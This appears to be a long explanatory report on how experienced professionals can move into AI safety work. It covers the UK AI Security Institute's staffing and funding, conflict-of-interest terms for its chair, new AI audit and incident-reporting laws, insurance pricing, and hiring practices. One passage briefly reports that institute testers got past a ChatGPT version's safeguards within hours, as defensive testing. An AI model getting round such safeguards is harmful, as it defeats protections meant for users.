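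|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | not given | more than 50 years |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 years |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | not given |

The first increase took 11 weeks, according to the first report from the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Over the next seven weeks the team added about 14 years of experience a week, but from November to January it added only 18 years in total. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, said the team had used this period to consolidate. Two prominent early recruits also stepped back, one to return to his university and the other partly to work on her own projects.

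Total years of experience is a strange measure of a team, because one professor with 20 years counts as much as ten people with two years each. The reports give no method for counting part-time staff, such as the first research director, who kept his post at Oxford. The figures also come from Hogarth, who was using the reports to recruit.

The Taskforce moved quickly early on partly because it worked with outside organisations. It had 11 partners by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024, including nonprofits and security firms that already knew how to test AI models. Two founders of a nonprofit joined the Taskforce on secondment. A manager who is used to choosing between hiring staff and hiring a supplier would recognise this approach.

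The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It began testing models before their release, and *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has now evaluated more than 30 models.

The number of tests doesn't show whether any model became safer as a result, and the institute keeps some of its results secret. Still, some evidence suggests that its work is useful. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, reports that the institute's staff got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults. It was the only government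 body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### How much of this was Hogarth's doing

The British government committed the first £100 million in April 2023, two months before Hogarth started. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to The Indian Express, its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

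Political support also gave Hogarth advantages that an ordinary manager couldn't have obtained. Several leading AI companies had promised the government early access to their models. The summit set a deadline that no department could ignore. The prime minister also released one of his senior officials, Oliver Ilott, to become the Taskforce's director.

Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on the Brexit negotiations. Hogarth wrote that building the team of civil servants had been as important as building the technical team, and that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, had worked on the government's Covid response and on its scheme to house Ukrainian refugees. When the government promoted Ilott, Adam Beaumont of the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him. Beaumont had been in government since 2007, according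 to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. So career officials directed the institute for its first three years, while Hogarth, an investor, chaired it.

Pay was an obstacle to recruitment. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, and admitted, "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The Taskforce was subject to the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of DSIT, but none of its four progress reports gives salaries, so it is unclear how much freedom it had to pay researchers more than other officials.

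Hogarth's background probably made the most difference in recruitment. He knew who the good researchers were, and many already knew him. The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce* reports that he announced his appointment on Twitter with a form for researchers who wanted to join. In July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that the Taskforce would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, but Irving joined seven months later. An official without Hogarth's contacts might have needed much longer to be taken seriously by such people, though a well-connected scientist might have done just as well.

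About ten countries or groups of countries had similar institutes by late 2024. The institutes' budgets and access to AI companies differ so much that a researcher would learn little about their leaders by comparing how quickly they hired under leaders from different backgrounds.

Few people could follow Hogarth's route, because ministers appointed him directly as chair. A mid-career manager is more likely to join through an ordinary civil service vacancy and do work like Brigit Goebelbecker's. As a strategy principal at the institute, she spent two years helping its executives set priorities and organise a growing staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that she would become the charity's first chief executive in October 2026, so work at a public institute can also prepare people to lead nonprofits.

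### What to do about an investor's shares

Hogarth owned shares in companies that the Taskforce might test, hire or influence. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms he agreed with the department's most senior official. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged not to gain personally from Stability AI.

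The sales used the price from June 2023, when he became chair. He received nothing for any increase in value after that, so he couldn't profit from anything the Taskforce did. Anthropic has since become far more valuable, so this condition may have cost him a lot of money.

He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered outside the Taskforce's scope. The sale was sensible because Faculty was a Taskforce partner by October 2023. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share confidential information with his other businesses.

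Hogarth continued to work at Plural while he chaired the Taskforce. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the Taskforce's scope. This arrangement depended on trust, since nobody could check whether something he learned in government affected his advice on other investments.

DSIT didn't publish the register of his interests until October 2024, 16 months after he started, and it gives neither the value of his holdings nor the dates of the sales. In October 2023, Byline Times (2023) asked what rules applied to the Taskforce's other members. The first progress report had said that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and that the usual rules on later jobs would apply when people left, but it didn't name anyone's investments.

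The UK government set some stricter terms for another entrepreneur in a public AI role, who had to stay out of all public purchasing decisions. If the entrepreneur had to sell shares, the department's top official could decide whether the entrepreneur could keep any increase in their value since the appointment.

Most mid-career applicants have simpler finances, but many own shares in a former employer or plan to return to their industry. Before resigning from their current job, they should ask which shares they would have to sell, at what price, and which jobs they couldn't take immediately after leaving government.

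### Moving between business and government

Henry de Zoete, who became the institute's director in August 2026, is another entrepreneur working in AI policy, but his career began in politics. He co-founded Look After My Bills, which helps consumers save money, and says he has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. According to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), he was a ministerial adviser in the education department from 2010 to 2013 and then worked on the campaign to leave the European Union. He later sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, and as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024 he helped set up the institute he now runs.

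His case is therefore weak evidence that a founder can move straight into policy. It fits MATS's finding better, because he had direct experience of government before he ran a company. His return also shows how little outsiders can learn about such appointments. When he rejoined the civil service part-time in March 2026, DSIT said it had followed the rules but didn't disclose his hours, pay or grade, or whether it had advertised the post.

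The institute again paired the entrepreneur with a career official. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. This fits the management research, which favoured pairing an outsider with an expert.

Jade Leung moved more directly from a company to the government. She led governance work at OpenAI before joining the Taskforce in October 2023, and became the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024. According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), she then became the prime minister's AI adviser while continuing to work at the institute. But she also had a doctorate on AI governance. Her career is a good model for a policy lead at an AI company, but less so for a manager from another industry.

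### Fellowships, secondments and their limits

A policy fellowship is one way for people without such a background to get experience. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours recommended several, including the Talos Fellowship, which focuses on European policy, and the fellowships run by GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that several hundred people finish governance fellowships each year. Most programmes receive plenty of applications, yet at least a few have accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because many applicants don't meet the basic requirements. A large number of applications therefore shouldn't necessarily put off a qualified person.

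Fellowships differ in how much they teach about government. MATS's interviewees thought placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or industry bodies was far more valuable than having them do a policy project on their own. A former executive who already writes well may learn much more from watching a committee amend a bill than from spending three months on a paper. Applicants could ask where last year's fellows worked each day, whom they met, and how many now have policy jobs. They could also ask how many had previous careers, since a programme designed for recent graduates may pay too little for someone with a family.

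A secondment, in which an employer lends an employee to another organisation, can be less risky because the person usually has a job to return to. But it creates a conflict of interest if the employer sells AI or hopes to win government contracts. People who can't leave their job can still respond to public consultations, which the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours count as policy experience. For example, an operations director could explain how long a company would need to investigate an incident before reporting it, which officials may not know.

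Requirements for citizenship, security clearance and location rule out many otherwise suitable people. Some public posts also require a degree in law or policy. A British operations director can apply to the AI Security Institute in London, but usually can't become an official in Washington or at the European Commission in Brussels. They could still work for a think tank or advocacy group in either city if they can get a visa.

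The same rules help people with the right passport. Few European citizens know the field, so a manager from Poland or Spain who learned it could face less competition in Brussels than an equally good American would in Washington. People outside Europe and the United States have fewer options. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in those places, and that the few programmes open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

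## Auditing, compliance and insurance

New laws on AI create work inside companies as well as in government. If a law requires a developer to report serious incidents within three days, somebody has to decide what counts as serious, and an auditor may later ask for proof that the report went out on time. Banks and drug companies have employed people to do similar work for decades. Accountants, compliance officers and insurers can probably use more of what they already know here than in most other AI safety jobs.

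### What the laws require

| Law | Main requirement | Starts | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with yearly audits | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | Yes |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for approving expert auditors | By 1 January 2028 | No |
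| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state | 1 January 2029 | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers document general-purpose models, and reduce the risks of the most powerful | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only American AI law that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. An independent auditor checks every year whether the company has complied. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million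 for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The audit checks whether the company complies with its framework, not whether the model is safe. The framework has to address ten subjects, but the company chooses its own thresholds for danger. A company could therefore get a good report by fully following a weak framework.

California regulates the auditors instead. After 2028, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with state law must register first, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as a first for the country. The text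 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one of these organizations, but they may still want to, because a court can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, help the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

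These laws directly create only a modest number of auditing jobs. If a dozen companies each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the Illinois audits would take the equivalent of 30 full-time auditors. Demand could grow, as DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would make large developers hire licensed verification organisations and that Virginia is studying the idea.

Compliance teams will probably need more people than auditors will. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In New York, the 72 hours can start when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so a compliance manager has to settle in advance who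 makes that judgement outside working hours and how they record the time. New York also expects summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. Illinois requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised one and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

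A bank's compliance officer has run systems like these, and might also be well suited to working for the regulator, because the office that will enforce the RAISE Act is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that in November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit.

### Voluntary promises

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not a law, and nobody can enforce it in court.

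The companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators are also voluntary. Anthropic made such a pledge in September, and OpenAI promised to match it, which led to OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, METR and two other groups. These evaluators study the models themselves, which the Illinois auditors may never do, but the company decides what the evaluators can see. An Illinois auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Someone choosing between the two kinds of work should ask what happens if the company refuses a request.

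### An audit step by step

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will test every new version of a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a named executive will approve the results before release. An audit of this promise would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor sets the scope, for example every version released in 2028, including those that only staff used.
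2. The auditor agrees the criteria, which are the rules to compare the company's conduct with. Here they are the law and the company's promise, but the two sides still have to agree how large a change makes a "new version".
3. To gather evidence, the auditor takes a list of releases from the engineers' records, not from the team that did the testing. For each release, the auditor looks for a test report and an approval with an earlier date.
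4. The auditor writes up the findings. If three versions went out without a test, the report should explain how that happened and what the company should change.
5. The auditor gives an opinion. In Illinois this is a judgement on whether the developer "substantially complied", with the lead auditor's signature.

Financial auditors do all of this already. They know how to stay independent of a client, document their work so that another auditor can follow it, and test a sample when there are too many records to read. Sampling needs some care here, though. If the developer released 60 versions and skipped the test for three, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss all three with this probability:

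(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57

If three of a company's 60 model releases were never tested, an auditor who checks 25 at random has a 19% chance of missing all three. A few wrong invoices rarely make a company's accounts misleading, but a single untested model could be dangerous. The auditor should therefore check all 60 releases and use sampling only for routine matters such as staff training.

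### What financial auditors lack

Accountants compare a company's books with detailed standards that took decades to develop, but AI has no standards as settled as these. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason, while a supporter replied that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The reply explains why audits are valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet audit AI well. AB 1405 makes some allowance for missing standards by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

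An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead relies on an existing agency and on working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. People who have helped competitors agree on an industry standard could be useful in these groups.

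Most accountants also can't judge whether a technical test would have revealed a dangerous ability, though they can confirm that it took place before a release. In the misconfigured safety tests of 2026, the records could have been complete and accurate while the network was open to the internet. Illinois deals with this by requiring audit firms to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of advanced models. An accountant could therefore lead an audit in which researchers assess the tests.

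California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards for independence and competence if they follow their profession's own rules. A licence is therefore an advantage in this market, though it is weak evidence that the holder understands AI.

Access may be harder than either of these. An Illinois developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. But auditors normally keep enough evidence to defend their conclusions, and AB 1405 requires them to keep it for ten years. A firm that combined an Illinois audit with a California one would have to negotiate what evidence it could take away.

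### Internal audit and the three lines

Before these laws existed, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies adopt ordinary corporate risk management. His 2022 paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* adapts a model that banks and other large companies use. The first line is the managers who build and release products and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the risk, compliance and similar teams that advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board.

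In 2023 Schuett argued that leading AI developers needed internal audit, the third line. Internal auditors could find practices that weren't working, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Because they are employees, they can examine the company all year instead of for a few weeks. But he didn't claim the three-lines model was enough, and there is little good evidence about how well it works, even in banking. One weakness is that each of the three groups can assume another has checked something.

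Companies have adopted parts of Schuett's proposal. Anthropic created the post of responsible scaling officer to oversee its safety policy, which is second-line work, and OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security, but neither is an internal audit team. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, comes closer to the proposal. Under the code, signatories should assign responsibility for managing risks, for monitoring that work and for independent assurance, which the head of internal audit could provide. Signing the code doesn't show that a company has given its auditors enough staff or authority.

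An experienced internal auditor is used to learning how an unfamiliar department works and then telling its head what is wrong. An auditor applying to an AI company could ask whether its internal auditors can examine decisions to release a model, and whether the chief executive can stop them from reporting to the board.

### What an insurer would charge

An insurer starts with the expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its cost. If a company has a 0.5% chance each year of a $10 million loss from its AI system, the expected loss is:

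0.005 × $10,000,000 = $50,000

The insurer must also cover its costs and make a profit. If costs take 30% of the premium and profit takes 10%, the remaining 60% must cover the expected loss of $50,000, so the premium is $50,000 / 0.6, or about $83,000. An insurer that believes a safety measure would reduce the chance of a loss to 0.3% could lower the premium to $50,000. The company then has a reason to spend up to about $33,000 a year on the measure.

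This works well for car insurance because insurers have records of millions of accidents. For AI, nobody knows whether 0.5% is right. If the true chance is between 0.1% and 2.5%, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $250,000. An insurer would need about 600 company-years without a claim to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.5%, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. By then its customers would probably be using different models.

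The other difficulty is that many customers may suffer losses at once. An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects five claims a year. If the losses are independent, it should receive more than 12 claims only about once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 customers rely on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, the insurer receives no claims in 199 years out of 200 and $10 billion of claims in the other. The expected annual loss is the same, but the insurer would need about 120 years of premiums to pay those claims.

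Insurers can limit this danger by capping their total payout, insuring users of different models and buying insurance of their own. Experienced underwriters know how to do this, but they are less likely to know which products share an underlying model, or whether two models from different companies have the same weakness.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with auditing. It developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas including security, reliability and data protection. Companies can have their agents audited against the standard, and the results help an insurer set the price of coverage. AIUC's founders include Rajiv Dattani, who was a McKinsey partner working with insurers and then chief operating officer of METR, and Rune Kvist, who previously worked at Anthropic. Their careers suggest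 that insurance experience can be very useful to someone who also learns the field, though one young company is not enough to show that the insurance is priced correctly.

AIUC deals mainly with losses that businesses might claim for, such as those caused by an AI agent leaking customer data. These losses are much easier to insure than a catastrophe. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to buy $100 billion of cover, and few insurers could pay such a claim.

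### Audits that the audited company pays for

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Critics fear that AI audits will turn into paperwork, with each developer choosing a firm that asks for documents and raises few objections.

The new laws contain several remedies. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result and prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, though it doesn't define "financial interest". The developer must publish the audit report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. In California, auditors can't check their own work or seek a job with the client during an audit, and the state can remove them from its register if they break the rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 also banned them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law doesn't.

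The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that enforcing an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 firms registered and their fees covered even the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep small specialist firms out.

Under all of these remedies, the developer can still choose its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

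A state could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily, though there are so few qualified AI auditors that many might have conflicts of interest. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second AI auditor would need access to the same version of the model and agreement on how to test it.

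## Learning the field and getting hired

Unlike an accountant who wants to audit AI developers in California, most people from business have no legally recognised licence to show an AI safety employer, who may not even know what their old job title means. They have to learn about the field and then convince someone that they have learned enough, often while working full-time.

In 2026, the two researchers who had collected eight accounts from employers interviewed 25 more people: 18 experienced professionals who had made a serious effort to enter the field, and 7 people who lead organisations or work on finding and placing staff. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Thirteen people called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made.

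Most of the professionals came to the researchers through the earlier study, which described how hard it was for outsiders to get into the field, so people who had struggled were probably more likely to take part. The researchers also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. Their interviews show what can go wrong, but can't be used to estimate how often experienced people succeed.

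### The first months

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes her first six months of this transition. She was a freelance web designer who became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video about it. She took an introductory course on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the AI safety field grew out of this movement. Two careers advisers told her the field needed her skills and encouraged her to volunteer and take a course on AI safety.

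By June 2026 she had completed a short BlueDot course, attended a conference in London and almost finished two unpaid web projects for organisations in the field. She had some promising leads but no paid contract.

Much of this effort went into gaining context. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025), who blogs about fieldbuilding, says this includes knowing what each organisation does and how it expects to reduce risk, well-known books, the history of effective altruism, and more than 20 terms such as "crux" (the point on which a disagreement depends). One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and couldn't see why. After attending an effective altruism conference, this person told gergo that they now understood why.

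In gergo's view, context matters less in operations, communications and information security than in fieldbuilding, raising money from the field's own donors, and middle and upper management. This is awkward for mid-career people, because the senior posts that match their experience often require the most context.

The knowledge applicants need also varies between employers. 80,000 Hours contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where a detailed view of AI risk shapes all the work, with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which covers many subjects and has less of a house view.

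### How long it takes to learn enough

Several of the employers behind the eight accounts thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build, so on this view employers should hire people who already have them and teach the rest. Someone who does operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects made the same argument when Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, their three-month programme for generalists. They thought a really good manager would need only two or three weeks to learn enough.

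One of the people behind the residency replied that learning the field can take months and often doesn't happen at all. Newcomers tend to start with wrong ideas about the field's priorities, which matters because a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. In a comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the post that announced the residency, an organiser of educational programmes said they had also struggled with hires from outside the field. They found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done.

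The reader who doubted that weeks would be enough without mentoring pointed to the deep disagreements in AI safety about what will happen and what would help. A newcomer can reduce each view to a few bullet points and believe they have understood it, a mistake this reader admitted making.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want the knowledge in advance:

- **Decisions:** Senior staff make choices that depend on the field's unusual beliefs, such as which journalists to work with or how much risk to the organisation's reputation to accept.
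- **Culture:** Small organisations run largely on trust and shared values, and people who believe in the mission tend to do better work and enjoy it more.
- **Training:** Much of the knowledge is unwritten, and busy staff are reluctant to spend time passing it on.

The decision-making argument is the strongest for senior jobs. The culture argument is mainly a reason to look for commitment, which a newcomer can have from the start. Training is a burden for a team of eight, but an employer can reduce it. Some organisations now run reading groups for new staff, send them to conferences or give them a mentor.

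Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "enough" knowledge, which depends on the job. The outsider in the eight accounts who learned enough within weeks dealt with outside institutions, where professional experience probably counted for a lot. Deciding which research programme to close would require more knowledge of the field. For jobs that involve judging other people's plans, three to six months seems a reasonable middle estimate, based on Longview's advertisement for policy grantmakers, which emphasised what candidates could learn in that time.

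An employer could also test how fast a candidate learns. It could pay two finalists, one of them from outside the field, to read the same ten documents over a week, then ask each to divide a budget among three projects and defend the result. If the outsider makes sensible choices, months of previous reading can't be essential for that decision.

### Commitment, vocabulary and unfamiliar CVs

Some employers may mistake ignorance of the field's language for a lack of commitment. Five of the people interviewed about hiring in the 2026 study described questions that were meant to assess values but instead tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended and whether they used the right words. Someone who has spent a few months at the right events can answer such questions well without caring much about AI risk.

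Not all employers hire this way. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that candidates must take the risks seriously and understand the idea that AI could develop very fast, but he doesn't mind if they have never heard the phrase "takeoff speed". He had set out to recruit beyond the community and warned that he might be in a minority. Some employers in the eight accounts went further and argued that people who apply despite the low pay have already shown commitment.

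Employers also have trouble interpreting experience. In the 2026 study, three organisations said they found credentials from outside the field hard to interpret, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. One person with about fifteen years in digital products met organisations that couldn't think of a use for those skills. Another candidate with a product background was told to prove their initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build. Even a professional who matches candidates with employers had to screen for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

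Stereotypes can make this worse. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. But public health workers often have to design a response to a new problem with too little information or money, which seems a lot like working in AI safety. One of gergo's readers had often met prejudice against older people, while another, who had just turned 50, had not. The second had needed to learn how younger colleagues communicate, but compared this to any other change of field.

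Still, a strong CV doesn't guarantee good work. One organisation in the 2026 study found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well because they were thorough, set sensible priorities and used their own judgement. This supports testing people on the work itself, which most employers in the eight accounts already did for operations jobs. But a test is only useful if it resembles the job, and one candidate's test focused on a different skill from the main one in the job description.

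### From application to offer

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Employers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate at first, so reading 670 applications would take about 6 to 56 hours. If each applicant spent four hours applying, together they would spend 2,680 hours on one vacancy. Even if nine-tenths of them used AI to apply in almost no time, the other 67 would spend 268 hours, and at most one of them would get the job.

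AI has made the first stage of hiring harder for both employers and applicants. Employers described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be believable, and one recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. As a result, honest candidates who write well have more trouble standing out. They also compete with many other good candidates. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go straight to the next stage.

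Candidates who advance can face a very long hiring process. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the candidate would expect for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know their earlier work.

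Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. But an empty post leaves work undone, which is easy to overlook. A technology professional in the study preferred the approach of some large companies, which offer the job to the first candidate who meets all the criteria. An employer that does this may miss someone slightly better who applies a week later, but it could save months.

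Several candidates met interviewers who were still learning how to judge people for operations or communications jobs, and some of those interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI. Business managers could help, since many have interviewed dozens of people for such jobs.

Seven people in the study wanted more feedback. A rejected candidate often can't tell whether they lacked a skill, explained themselves badly or lost to someone better. At least one organisation sends rejected candidates a summary of common problems at the stage they reached, which takes far less time than writing individual feedback. Employers miss out on feedback too. One candidate kept quiet about problems with an organisation's hiring process because the organisation was also a reference and in close contact with other possible employers.

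### Comparing the ways in

The costs in this table are rough, and nobody has compared the routes by following similar people along each of them.

| Route | Cost to the candidate | Evidence that it leads to a job |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Conferences, meetings, perhaps months of volunteering | Nearly all the employers in the eight accounts relied on personal connections |
| Open application | Several hours each, much more for later stages | Some people succeed, but hundreds may compete |
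| Course | A few hours to several weeks | Many people in the field took one, but it may not be enough for a generalist job |
| Published writing | Perhaps a few days for each piece | Several hiring managers say it helps, and others doubt it for operations |
| Contract work | Little unpaid time, but contracts are hard to find | Recommendations from hiring managers and a few success stories |
| Transition programme | Days to months, sometimes away from home | Some job counts, but few figures for experienced people |

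Referrals seem to matter most for senior jobs. gergo guessed that 30% to 50% of paid jobs never go through an open hiring round. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed but thought the figure was above 80% for senior people and about 20% for junior ones. Neither estimate is based on a count. If Barnes is roughly right, an experienced manager who only answers advertisements will miss most suitable jobs.

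A newcomer can start to get referrals by meeting people. A weekend at an effective altruism conference can include dozens of one-on-one conversations, and 80,000 Hours also recommends short emails that mention something specific in the recipient's work. But an employer who replied to Marais said that asking trusted contacts for names, though it worked well, meant never hiring from outside his own circle.

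Talent Commons, a database from Kairos, lets organisations share information about people who have applied for jobs or attended programmes. It could help someone who narrowly missed one job hear about another. It could also spread a bad first impression, so candidates may want to check their profile, which they have a right to see in full. They also have a right to leave the database.

Employers disagree more about the value of writing. 80,000 Hours reports that several hiring managers find it easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online, because a CV can't show what someone understands. The employer who replied to Marais was sceptical, and thought candidates should show they had succeeded at the work they wanted to do, which usually isn't writing. An events manager would probably learn and prove more by running a small workshop than by publishing an essay on AI policy.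 For someone seeking a job in strategy or communications, the essay may be better evidence.

Contract work lets an employer see someone's work before committing to hire them. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that too few people use it. An experienced recruiter might spend a month redesigning an organisation's interviews and leave with a reference, even if no permanent job follows. One person cited by 80,000 Hours helped to run an event and then got a full-time job through a referral.

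Volunteering can achieve the same thing, but it is riskier for the volunteer. Marais had heard rumours of exploitation, which she thought could easily happen when people care about a cause, need unpaid experience to get hired, and feel they ought to make sacrifices. A volunteer can reduce the risk by agreeing on a specific piece of work and an end date.

### What transition programmes have achieved

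The Generator Residency is the best-funded attempt so far to train generalists for AI safety jobs. It offered $6,000 a month and covered housing and travel. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, its first residents spent the summer of 2026 in Berkeley on projects that often resembled ordinary jobs. One worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, and another focused on recruiting and strategy at METR. A third interviewed more than ten managers in the field about their difficulties and began testing a course for new managers.

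When advertising for someone to lead the programme, Kairos called this first group successful but gave no placement rate. The organisers hoped that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs at suitable organisations within 12 months of the programme's end. That deadline falls in August 2027, so it is too early to say whether they succeeded. The result will depend partly on how many of the 27 the organisers count as looking for work.

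It is also unclear how much the residency can help mid-career people. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a May 2026 panel discussion, described the residency as an early-career programme. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* reports that some people in the audience, many of whom the residency had just turned down, grew frustrated as they heard how urgently the field needed generalists.

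The panel did include two people from outside the field. Joping Chai had worked for a consulting company, an online retailer and Singapore's public service before managing people and operations at Apollo Research. Yordanos Asmare had spent more than a decade on recruitment and operations at venture capital firms, start-ups and charities before leading people operations at FAR.AI, a research laboratory. Both do work that exists in almost every industry. Their careers show that outsiders can get such jobs, but not how often they do, since the organizers of an event about getting hired naturally invite people who succeeded.

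Kairos has identified about 80 people who found full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Staff used an AI agent to search for former participants and checked each result by hand, so they may have missed some. Readers can't calculate a success rate without the total number of participants, but one programme expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round alone. Most of the programmes serve students and aspiring researchers, so the figure is weak evidence about a 45-year-old finance director's chances.

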